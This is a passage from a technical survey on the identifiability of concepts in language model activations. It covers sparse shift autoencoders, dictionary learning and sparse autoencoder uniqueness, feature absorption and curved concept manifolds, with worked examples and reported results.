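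The general theorem requires the filters to be diverse enough for such calculations. In particular, for any two atomic concepts, some dataset must be filtered on the first but not the second. The analyst does not have to know which concepts each filter used. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that every atomic concept's value can be recovered up to order, scale and a shift of its zero point. This guarantee does not cover directions outside the span of the chosen concepts. For n atomic concepts, n + 2 datasets are typically enough, including the unfiltered one, however many latent dimensions there are. Seven datasets are therefore typically enough for five concepts, whereas adapting Khemakhem and colleagues' proof would require 11.

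In simulations with nonlinear mixing, the average MCC was 0.96 for two concepts in a three-dimensional latent space and 0.87 for four concepts in an eight-dimensional one. Rajendran and colleagues also applied the framework to truthfulness in a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They assumed that the model already represents truthfulness linearly and averaged the activation differences between true and false answers to the same question, which should cancel whatever else varies between the answers. Steering with this average raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 25.7% to 28.8%. Giving more weight to pairs that resembled the current question raised accuracy to 29.5%, but also changed the model's other predictions more. This experiment does not test the theorem, because it uses one concept, known in advance, and no filtered datasets.

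### Pairs that differ in a few unknown concepts

Pairs can help even if nobody knows which concepts differ within them. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They assume that activations are linear in the concepts, z = Au. If the concepts change by Δu between the two texts in a pair, the activation changes by Δz = AΔu. Concepts that don't change within any pair drop out of this equation. We therefore need only the columns of A for the m concepts that change in some pair, and from here on Δu includes only those concepts.

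A sparse shift autoencoder has an encoder r, which turns Δz into a code of m numbers, and a decoder q, which turns the code back into Δz. Both are linear apart from constant offsets. Training minimises

E‖Δz − q(r(Δz))‖²

subject to the average number of nonzero entries in r(Δz) being at most β. An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes the activations themselves instead of their differences.

Without the sparsity constraint, the method can recover the concept changes only up to an invertible linear map. Let A now contain only the m relevant columns, and suppose that they are linearly independent and that the changes Δu span all m dimensions. Using the pseudoinverse of A as the encoder and A as the decoder then gives perfect reconstruction. Ignoring offsets, let R and Q be the matrices of any encoder and decoder that reconstruct perfectly. Then QRAΔu = AΔu for every change that occurs, and because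 the changes span the space, QRA = A. The m × m matrix RA must be invertible, since otherwise QRA would have lower rank than A. With L = (RA)⁻¹, the decoder is Q = AL and the code is L⁻¹Δu, so each column of the decoder may change several concepts at once.

The sparsity constraint removes this ambiguity. In the earlier review example, the activation was (total length, amount of praise), so adding 100 words of praise changed it by (1, 1) and adding 100 words of complaint changed it by (1, 0). The table shows three pairs of reviews and two possible codes.

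| What changed | Activation difference | Code as praise, complaint | Code as total, praise minus complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | (2, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Complaint | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, −3) |
| Both | (−1, 1) | (1, −2) | (−1, 3) |

Both codes allow perfect reconstruction, but the first has four nonzero entries and the second has six. With many pairs, we could also see the concept directions by plotting the differences. The differences for pairs in which only praise changes lie along one line through the origin, those for pairs in which only complaint changes lie along another, and the rest are scattered over the plane. The two lines are the concept directions, but their order and scale remain unknown.

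Joshi and colleagues prove the general result for β equal to the average number of concepts that change. Because L⁻¹ is invertible, we can match each concept with a different code entry that depends on it. If the sizes of the changes have a joint density, an entry that depends on several concepts is nonzero with probability one whenever any of them changes. The code therefore has at least as many nonzero entries as there are changed concepts. If an entry mixes its own concept with another, it is also nonzero when the other changes and its own does not, so the average number of nonzero entries exceeds β. To guarantee that this case occurs, the theorem requires that for any two concepts, each sometimes changes while the other stays fixed. With three concepts, it is enough for every input pair to change exactly two, provided all three combinations occur.

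The density condition excludes changes of a fixed size. Suppose that switching a word from masculine to feminine always adds the vector a, switching from English to French always adds b, and pairs that differ in gender, language or both are equally common. Representing these three kinds of change with the directions a and b takes one, one and two nonzero entries, respectively. Using a and a + b instead takes one, two and one. Both choices have the same average, so the constraint cannot determine which directions are correct. One of Joshi and colleagues' test sets has this mix of word pairs, so their theorem does not explain a good score on it unless the sizes of the changes vary.

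### How well sparse shifts work

In simulations with ten concepts, up to seven of which changed at once, the sparse shift autoencoder had an MCC of 0.993, compared with 0.769 for a plain affine autoencoder. Joshi and colleagues then tested it on last-layer activations of Gemma-2-2B. The table compares its MCC with those of GemmaScope (an ordinary sparse autoencoder) and a linear probe trained on labels.

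| Pairs | Sparse shifts | GemmaScope | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.879 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.890 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
| English to French or German | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
| Biographies | 0.823 | 0.739 | 0.973 |

The first three datasets consist of roughly 100 to 200 pairs, mostly of single words. The labelled probe did best on the other four, which contain longer texts. The largest advantage over GemmaScope, on translations into two languages, almost disappeared with Pythia-70M, where the scores were 0.709 and 0.697. When only one concept varies, as in the first row, there is nothing to disentangle, so a high score does little to test the theorem.

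The theorem assumes that the code has exactly one entry per varying concept. In a separate test on five datasets, codes of the right length scored between 0.93 and 0.99, while longer codes scored only 0.69 to 0.76. Yet the longer codes gave better steering directions. Joshi and colleagues also suggest pairing texts at random, but two random texts may differ in almost everything, so the number of varying concepts could exceed the number of dimensions, which the theorem does not allow.

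The learned gender direction produced female pronouns in generated text at a lower steering strength than GemmaScope's did. This doesn't establish that the direction is the right one. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that geometrically different vectors had equivalent effects on behaviour for five traits in two models, even across varied prompts.

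### Using the encoder's gradients

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses no labels, environments or pairs. It assumes that a trained image encoder represents the factors linearly and looks for a matrix that recovers them up to order and scale. Principal component analysis can find this matrix if the factors are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie along perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis can find it under the conditions described earlier. For dependent factors, the paper uses the encoder's gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects each coordinate.

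One of their methods assumes that small changes in different factors affect different pixels, as when one factor moves a bird's head and another its wing. It also assumes that the encoder ignores changes in the image that no factor could produce. They prove that, under these assumptions, directions whose gradients involve disjoint sets of pixels must be the factors, whatever the factors' distribution. A second method makes the weaker assumption that the factors' effects on the image are perpendicular, as Gresele and colleagues proposed. That assumption alone leaves some cases ambiguous, so the method also requires the relative sizes of the effects to differ between at least two images.

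Each method scored 1.00 on a measure of one-to-one recovery when synthetic images met only its own conditions. When the images met only the other method's conditions, the first method scored 0.26 and the second 0.24. On more realistic images with two correlated factors, the first method gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered four kinds of autoencoder. For an image classifier, however, independent component analysis scored 0.652 and the first method 0.369 when the factors were uncorrelated. With moderately correlated factors, the first method did better, but the scores were only 0.392 and 0.311.

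Text rarely meets the first method's main condition. For example, translating "The film was wonderful" into French changes nearly every word, including the words that express its tense and sentiment. Neither method can handle superposition, and independent component analysis can't either.

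## Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders as approximate inverses

Dictionary learning can handle superposition because it assumes that few features are active at once. It uses the model from compressed sensing, z = Au, where the columns of A are feature directions and at most k of the m entries of u are nonzero. In compressed sensing A is known, but here the analyst knows neither A nor u, and looks for a dictionary D and sparse codes that reproduce the activations. Rocchi and colleagues show that many concept extraction methods have this form and differ only in their constraints. One allows only one active atom (column of D) per input, another requires the atoms to be perpendicular, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compute the codes with a small trained network.

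An encoder can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering the features that produced them. Perfect reconstruction makes the encoder a right inverse of the decoder, meaning that it maps each activation z to some code that the decoder maps back to z. Recovering the features requires a left inverse of A, which maps Au back to u. An encoder that reconstructs perfectly is guaranteed to be such a left inverse, up to order and scale, only if the dictionary is correct and each activation has a single sparse code.

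### When sparse codes determine the dictionary

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If a dictionary's spark is above 2k, any 2k of its columns are independent, so every k-sparse code is unique once the dictionary is known, as we saw for compressed sensing.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing a matrix's spark is NP-hard. A common substitute is the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different unit columns. If μ(2k − 1) < 1, the spark exceeds 2k. But this test is very conservative. The Welch bound implies that 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.033, so the test cannot pass for more than 15 active features.

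Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the same spark condition also determines an unknown dictionary if the codes are varied enough. Any dictionary of m atoms that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes then equals A, up to the order and scale of the columns.

The proof is short for k = 1. Suppose we observe each feature on its own at least once, and another dictionary B explains every activation with a single atom. Then each column of A is a multiple of some column of B. Two columns of A cannot be multiples of the same column of B, because they would be parallel and the spark of A would be 2. Since A and B have the same number of columns, their columns match one to one.

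For larger k, the activations from a given set of k features lie in a k-dimensional subspace. If we observe enough of them in general position, at least k of them must use the same k atoms of B, because B has only finitely many sets of k atoms. These k activations span the subspace, so the k atoms must span it too. So every subspace spanned by k columns of A is also spanned by k columns of B.

The remaining step is to get from subspaces to single columns. Because the spark exceeds 2k, two of these subspaces intersect only in the span of the features they share. Intersecting all the subspaces that involve a given feature therefore leaves only the line along its column. Hillar and Sommer prove that the columns of B must lie along the same lines, without assuming anything about B's spark.

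This takes a lot of data. With randomly drawn codes, k + 1 activations for every set of k features are enough. That is 30 activations for five features with two active, but more than 10¹²² for 16,384 features with 40 active. Fewer may suffice, but no dataset could contain every combination of 40 features. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) reviews an earlier theorem that also uses k + 1 activations per set, and remarks that one of the theorem's conditions more or less assumes uniqueness.

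The codes must also be varied. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that reconstruction alone cannot separate two features that always occur together. If their values vary independently, their joint contribution fills a plane, and any two independent directions in that plane reproduce it equally well. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that when the codes are sufficiently varied, small reconstruction errors, such as those from noise, lead to small errors in the dictionary and the codes. It also extends part of the uniqueness result to dictionaries with more atoms than there are features.

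### Five features in a plane

Let f₁ to f₅ be unit vectors in the plane at angles of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, so that their tips form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring vectors have an inner product of 0.31, and all other pairs have −0.81. Any two of the vectors are linearly independent but any three are dependent, so the spark is 3.

If only one feature is active at a time, the spark exceeds 2k and the features are identifiable. The activations lie along five lines, which we could find by plotting the activations. If two features can be active at once, the spark would have to exceed 4, which is impossible in a plane.

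The activation f₁ + f₂ has a projection of 1.31 on f₁ instead of 1, because f₂ contributes 0.31. The activation also equals −1.618·f₄. If negative coefficients are allowed, a search for the fewest active atoms would therefore return f₄, which is not active.

Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out f₄, but two other explanations remain:

f₁ + f₂ = 2.618·f₁ + 1.618·f₃ = 2.618·f₂ + 1.618·f₅.

All three decompositions use two atoms. Minimising the sum of the coefficients selects the correct one, whose sum is 2, compared with 4.236 for each of the others. If we allow negative coefficients and minimise the sum of their absolute values, the solution is again f₄, with a sum of 1.618.

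The pentagon example also shows that the weaker coherence condition *Enforcing Orderedness* gives for uniqueness, μ(k − 1) < 1, is not sufficient. With two active features, μ(k − 1) is 0.81, yet the codes are not unique.

If the dictionary is also unknown, it may be impossible to determine the number of features from the data. Every point in the plane is a non-negative combination of at most two of three directions 120 degrees apart, so an SAE with three atoms could reconstruct the data perfectly. Knowing more about the features can help. For example, if the dictionary is known and every active feature has the value 1, the 15 activations with one or two of the five features active are all different, so each one determines which features are active.

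### How a sparse autoencoder computes a code

An SAE processes an activation z in three steps, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss:

- The encoder subtracts a bias vector b and multiplies the result by a matrix W, which gives one score per atom, W(z − b).
- The sparsifier sets most of the scores to zero. ReLU removes negative scores, TopK keeps the k largest, and JumpReLU keeps those above learned thresholds. The result is the code û.
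- The decoder combines the atoms, which are the columns of D, into the reconstruction ẑ = Dû + b.
- The loss is ‖z − ẑ‖². With ReLU, one adds λ times the sum of the coefficients to encourage sparsity.

The atoms are usually constrained to length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser, by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the coefficients. The penalty also shrinks coefficients even when the atoms are right, which Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give as a reason to use other sparsifiers. For example, if an activation of length 1 lies exactly along an atom, the loss (1 − a)² + λa is smallest when the coefficient a is 1 − λ/2 instead of 1.

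TopK avoids this shrinkage but requires a choice of k. In a synthetic experiment with 128 true features that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, TopK recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, also note that with a fixed k, an atom can become active only if another becomes inactive. They tested whether the atoms for "shovel" stay active in "yellow shovel". Sufficiently wide SAEs roughly showed this behaviour in artificial data, but in real phrases, adding adjectives deactivated atoms that had been active for the noun alone. The encoder may not be the cause, since a language model might represent a shovel differently once it has processed the word "yellow".

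### What a one-step encoder misses

For each activation, proper sparse coding searches for the code with at most k nonzero entries that gives the smallest reconstruction error, which is NP-hard in general. An SAE's encoder replaces this search with one matrix multiplication and a sparsifier, and it can fail to find the right code even when the dictionary is correct and the codes are unique.

In the pentagon example, with active features always equal to 1, the score for f₁ must be 1 when f₁ is active alone and must stay at 1 when f₂ or f₅ is also active. The row of W for f₁ must therefore be perpendicular to both f₂ and f₅. The only vector in the plane perpendicular to both is the zero vector, and a row of zeros gives every activation the same score. So no one-step encoder can return all the correct codes, although a lookup table with 15 entries could.

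An encoder with several steps can correct for the overlap between atoms. It starts from the zero code, compares the current reconstruction with the activation, and updates the code:

û ← TopK(û + Dᵀ(z − Dû)).

For f₁ + f₂ with k = 2, the coefficients of f₁ and f₂ after successive steps are 1.31, 0.90, 1.03, 0.99 and 1.00. But Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that even if an encoder matches the result of a full search, its codes may not correspond to the intended features.

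### Separate runs find different atoms

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on the same activations in the same order and varied only the random initial weights. They paired the atoms of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

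By this criterion, two SAEs with 32,768 atoms trained on one layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their atoms, and two with about 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the atoms in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs shared more atoms with each other than TopK SAEs did.

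Some unshared atoms had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest atom in the other run responded to fragments of words. A language model given the description of the first atom scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it was active. Atoms found in more runs were easier to describe on average, so many of those found in fewer runs may be less meaningful.

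The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. Shi and colleagues report a study in which 94% of the atoms in one SAE had a match in another, but those SAEs had only 3,072 atoms, and the study compared only decoder weights and didn't require one-to-one matches. Runs can also agree simply because they share an initialisation. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed, which may explain why other researchers found good matches between its layers. Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem with "archetypal" SAEs, whose reported stability came from an initialisation that all runs shared.

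Atoms that don't recur across runs may still carry shared information. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that these unstable atoms lay in similar low-dimensional subspaces in different runs. We would expect this if several features mostly occur together, because the data would then determine the subspace they span but not their individual directions.

The choice of directions matters when people edit activations using the atoms. Squires and Ravikumar point out that the same edit to a concept has different effects under different concept extractors. Suppose one encoder represents the pentagon activation as f₁ + f₂ and another represents it as 2.618·f₁ + 1.618·f₃. Setting the coefficient of f₁ to zero leaves f₂ with the first encoder and 1.618·f₃ with the second. These two vectors point 72 degrees apart.

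### Spurious minima

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which is not convex and has many local minima. A small example shows how training can get stuck. Suppose there are three features, each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.6, and exactly one feature is active at a time, with value 1. A dictionary of three atoms could reproduce the data perfectly with k = 1. But training may reach a state in which one atom lies halfway between features 1 and 2 and the other two lie along feature 3.

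The halfway atom accounts for 80% of the squared length of features 1 and 2, so the dictionary accounts for 87% overall. No small change to the dictionary can improve this figure, because the halfway atom is already the best compromise between features 1 and 2, and a duplicate atom would have to move a long way from feature 3 before it could represent either of them better. Any of the three features can end up with two atoms, depending on the initial weights.

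Tang and colleagues, whose theory Shi and colleagues summarise, describe SAE training as a piecewise biconvex problem. Within each piece, the loss is convex in the dictionary if the codes are fixed and convex in the codes if the dictionary is fixed, but not in both together. They use this to explain unused atoms and other common defects. Cui and colleagues calculated the optimal SAEs for some simplified settings and found that even these recover the true features only if the features are extremely sparse. Chen and colleagues prove recovery for one SAE variant, but their proof assumes a generative model for the activations.

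An SAE can also reach a low loss while recovering almost none of the features. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 3,200 atoms on sparse combinations of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the 3,200 true directions had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, 7 to 9% of them had such an atom, and nearly all of these were among the most common features.

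### Stable atoms do not guarantee stable codes

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) ask when two runs agree on codes as well as atoms, which is a question of statistical identifiability. In the pentagon example, two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still encode the same activation differently, since one may use f₁ and f₂ while the other uses f₁ and f₃.

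Their impossibility theorem generalises this by constructing a dictionary for which every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different atoms on some inputs. All the atoms lie in a single k-dimensional subspace, so any k linearly independent atoms can represent every point in it. The theorem therefore proves that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs have such dictionaries.

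To exclude these cases, they adapt the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing. Checking it for every set of atoms is infeasible, so they require it only for sets that occur in the data. For two independently drawn inputs, let S be the set of atoms active on at least one of them. The dictionary satisfies the approximate restricted isometry property if, for almost every such S, multiplying by D scales the squared length of any code that uses only atoms in S by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ.

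They prove that if two SAEs satisfy this condition, have small reconstruction errors on almost every input and produce varied enough codes, then their atoms and codes nearly agree, up to order and sign. The disagreement goes to zero as the reconstruction errors do. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, Nelson and colleagues found that one of their assumptions about the variety of the codes was too weak, and corrected it.

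The remaining requirements are still demanding. For any two atoms i and j, some pairs of inputs must have atom i as their only active atom in common. Other pairs, with i active on one input and j on the other, must have no active atoms in common. A single atom active on every input would violate both requirements.

To measure how closely a dictionary meets the isometry condition, they average (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of inner products between the atoms in S. This average is zero if the atoms are perpendicular. They also add it to the loss as a penalty. In practice, they take S to be the 2k atoms with the largest scores on a single input.

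### The synthetic and language-model results

Nelson and colleagues compared four SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40. The first was a plain TopK SAE. The second allowed negative coefficients and kept the 40 with the largest absolute values. The third added the isometry penalty, and the fourth, the full method, also used a five-step encoder.

They first tested these on artificial activations with 768 dimensions, each a noiseless combination of 40 of 4,096 random directions. In the table, atom similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms from two runs. Code overlap is the number of matched atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For the last column, they replaced each SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time and refits all the coefficients after each one.

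| Synthetic data | Squared error | Isometry measure | Atom similarity | Code overlap | Code overlap with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Full method | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

The code overlap rises from 0.113 to 0.997, but the test puts plain TopK at a disadvantage because the true features take both positive and negative values. An SAE with only non-negative coefficients would need 8,192 atoms to represent all of them. Allowing negative coefficients makes the atoms fairly stable, and a search with these atoms gives an overlap of 0.914. The one-step encoder achieves only 0.487 with the same atoms, and the five-step encoder closes this encoder gap.

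The isometry penalty makes almost no difference here because random directions need little correction. For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the measure's expected value is 79/768, or about 0.103, close to the values in the table. When the true directions came in clusters, the full method still raised the code overlap from 0.149 to 0.873.

The results for activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, which also have 768 dimensions, are quite different.

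| Pythia-160M | Squared error | Isometry measure | Atom similarity | Code overlap | Code overlap with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Full method | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The full method has the lowest reconstruction error but also the least stable atoms and codes. Its code overlap is 0.375, slightly below the plain TopK SAE's 0.398. Allowing negative coefficients, with no other change, gives the highest overlap, 0.631, and adding the isometry penalty reduces it. For DINOv2, an image model, the penalty raises the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585, but the full method again has the lowest overlap, 0.356.

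Nelson and colleagues think optimisation is the main obstacle. The five-step encoder reconstructs Pythia's activations best, so it is evidently expressive enough. They therefore suspect that training leads different runs to different solutions. They add that the SAEs may be too small for the data.

A mismatch between real activations and the sparse model could also explain the results. The synthetic data have an exact solution with the same number of atoms and the same k as the SAE. Their active coefficients are the 40 largest of 4,096 Gaussian draws and typically have absolute values above about 2.6, so it is clear which features are active. No such solution is known for Pythia, and the reconstruction error remains substantial, whereas the theorem guarantees close agreement only when the error is small. Many different codes may then be almost equally good. Tiny differences between two dictionaries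 could change which code a more thorough search chooses, while a one-step encoder responds more uniformly.

The last column supports this explanation. On Pythia, the search gives less consistent codes than the SAE's own encoder for all four variants, which would be surprising if each activation had one clearly best code. In Shi and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, with 16,384 features and only 4,096 atoms, encoders based on matching pursuit reconstructed well but recovered the features poorly, because they reduced the error by exploiting interference between the true directions. The full method may achieve its low error on Pythia in a similar way. To separate this from poor optimisation, one could repeat the synthetic experiment with noise and too few atoms, and check whether the full method still improves stability.

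### Absorption and splitting

Even perfect optimisation can produce misleading atoms, because they sometimes lower the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues derived one such case, called absorption, which Shi and colleagues restate. Suppose 10% of texts mention an animal other than a dog and 5% mention a dog. Let a and d be perpendicular unit directions for "animal" and "dog". A text about a cat has the activation a, and a text about a dog has a + d.

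With the atoms a and d, a text about a cat needs one coefficient of 1 and a text about a dog needs two, each equal to 1, so the average sum of coefficients over all texts is 0.20. If we replace d with (a + d)/√2, a text about a dog needs only one coefficient, √2, and the average falls to 0.17. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, and a one-step ReLU encoder can compute the coefficients for either. The penalty therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "animal" atom is inactive whenever the animal is a dog. Every text that activates this atom mentions an animal, so its examples look convincing, but the atom is inactive on a third of the texts that mention an animal.

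Uniqueness fails in this example because the codes are not varied enough, as "dog" never occurs without "animal". The directions are perpendicular, so superposition does not cause the failure, and the spark condition for k = 1 also holds.

Chanin and colleagues also found an example in Gemma-2-2B. One atom was active on words that begin with S and agreed well with a linear probe for this property (F1 score of 0.81). But it was inactive on the word "short", while an atom specific to that word was active. Setting the "short" atom to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while no other atom changed it by more than 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from the "short" atom. Across many SAEs, they estimated absorption rates of up to about 35%, though the estimates depend on thresholds they set by hand.

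Splitting occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one atom with several more specific ones. These may correspond to finer concepts in the model, but the loss can favour splitting even when no finer concepts exist. Makelov and colleagues (also covered in Shi and colleagues' survey) generated data from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 atoms had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two, for penalty weights up to about 7. A dictionary that is too narrow tends to merge correlated features into one atom, so no single width avoids all these errors.

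### Useful without being unique

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. On this view, different runs can disagree and still each give a useful decomposition. Nelson and colleagues' results offer some support. The code overlap of their four Pythia SAEs ranged from 0.375 to 0.631, but classifiers that used a few atoms to detect known concepts were almost equally accurate for all four, at between 90.6% and 90.9%. However, Shi and colleagues report that such tests can reach their maximum score even when the atoms match the true features poorly, so similar scores may be weak evidence.

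An SAE's usefulness also depends on the alternatives. If we already know which concept we want and have labels, we can train a probe on the original activations. In comparisons that Shi and colleagues review, classifiers based on SAEs did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, even with scarce data or wrong labels. For steering the output language of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a score of 84.5 for differences between average activations and 42.3 for the same method applied to SAE codes, although the two versions edited different layers.

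SAEs have a clearer advantage when nobody knows which concepts to look for. In work on Claude 3 Sonnet described by Shi and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues found atoms that seemed to respond to code vulnerabilities, sycophancy and deception. Changing certain atoms altered the model's output in ways that fitted these descriptions. The examples were selected successes, but researchers can test a proposed concept separately on labelled examples, so the dictionary it came from doesn't have to be unique. A missing atom is harder to interpret. If one SAE has no atom for deception, another training run might produce one, or more specific atoms might have absorbed the concept.

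## Curved concepts and local linear charts

Probes and dictionaries both represent concepts by fixed directions, but the values of some concepts lie along a curve. Suppose each moment in the week gives the activation (cos θ, sin θ), where θ makes one full turn each week, starting at midnight on Monday. A linear read-out rises along one half of this circle and falls along the other. For example, a read-out that is highest at noon on Wednesday has the same value at noon on Tuesday and noon on Thursday.

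A nonlinear read-out can return θ itself. This read-out is measurable and always right, but it jumps from 360 degrees to 0 when Sunday ends, so a little noise at that point can cause an error of almost a week. A continuous read-out g that returns a single number has no such jump, but it must give the same number to some pair of moments half a week apart. To see this, let D(θ) = g(θ) − g(θ + 180°). D is continuous and D(θ + 180°) = −D(θ), so D must be zero for some θ.

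This argument requires activations all the way around the circle. If only seven activations occur, one for each day, numbering them from 1 to 7 gives a stable read-out, with a Lipschitz constant of about 6.9. Whether the argument applies to a language model therefore depends on whether the model's activations ever fall between the days.

### Charts and their errors

We can cover a full circle without jumps by returning two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, or by using several overlapping read-outs that return one number each. The second approach comes from the geometry of manifolds. A k-dimensional manifold is a shape that looks like flat k-dimensional space near each of its points, as a circle looks like a line and a sphere like a plane. A chart is a patch of the manifold together with a map that gives every point in the patch k coordinates. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026),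 which applies these definitions to activations, requires the map and its inverse to be smooth. An atlas is a set of charts that together cover the manifold.

Two charts are enough for the week. One counts the hours since midnight at the start of Monday, and the other counts the hours since Thursday at noon. Each leaves out its own starting moment. Wherever both apply, we can convert between them by adding or subtracting 84 hours. Near the moment when one count resets, we can use the other chart.

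These charts still require a nonlinear calculation. A linear chart instead replaces each curved patch with a flat one, often the tangent space, which contains the directions in which a point can move while staying on the manifold to first order. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) divides these directions into those that change a text's meaning and those that do not.

If we approximate a unit circle with m equal chords, each chord spans an angle of 2π/m, and its midpoint lies cos(π/m) from the centre. The chords therefore miss the circle by at most 1 − cos(π/m), which is about 0.10 for seven chords and 0.034 for twelve. The tangent line at the middle of an arc misses the ends of the arc by the same amount.

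Halving the length of the pieces reduces the error to about a quarter. On a curved manifold of dimension k, reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 10^(k/2) times as many pieces. That is about three times as many for a curve and 100,000 times as many for a ten-dimensional manifold.

### Curves in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that need more than one dimension. They excluded cases that a rotation can split into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. They then grouped sparse autoencoder atoms by cosine similarity and inspected what each group reconstructed. This revealed the weekday circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B mentioned earlier, and similar circles for the months.

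*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) explains when such a shape reflects the concept. It treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair. If this set is closed and bounded, and a continuous one-to-one map takes the values to activation directions, then the directions form a shape with the same topology as the set. For example, a cycle becomes a loop, and a timeline becomes a curve with two ends.

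Path lengths can also match, up to a constant factor. Suppose two concept values a small distance d apart map to unit vectors with cosine similarity g(d²), where g is smooth and decreasing near zero. Unit vectors with cosine similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart, so these are about √(−2g′(0))·d apart. Adding up many small steps shows that the map multiplies the length of every path by the same constant. Straight-line distances between activations need not be proportional to distances between concept values.

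Modell and colleagues tested this on the years from 1900 to 1999 in GPT2-small. They linked each activation to its nearest neighbours and measured distances along the links. The order of the years along the curve closely matched the calendar, with rank correlations of 0.97 and over 0.99 on two measures. Distances along the curve did not match the number of years between dates, but they correlated at 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), 2019 being the year GPT-2 was released. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose this scale after the simpler one had failed, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the ordering.

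A curved timeline also helps the network by making more functions of the year available to linear read-outs. If years lay along a straight line, any linear read-out would only rise or fall with time, so it could not single out the 1960s. If the activation contains both the year t and t², the linear read-out −t² + 2ct peaks at t = c. A curve that bends through more dimensions makes more functions available.

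According to *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent integers on a helix with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three models, but found clean one-dimensional curves only where the token alone determined the value. Other quantities had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations.

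The shape of a concept can also change with the prompt. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that when a prompt includes a rule that conflicts with the usual order of the days of the week, the activations for the days move towards the new order. The experiments cover at most twelve average activations per concept at one late layer, but they suggest a chart fitted to one kind of prompt may fail on another.

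### Is the weekday circle continuous?

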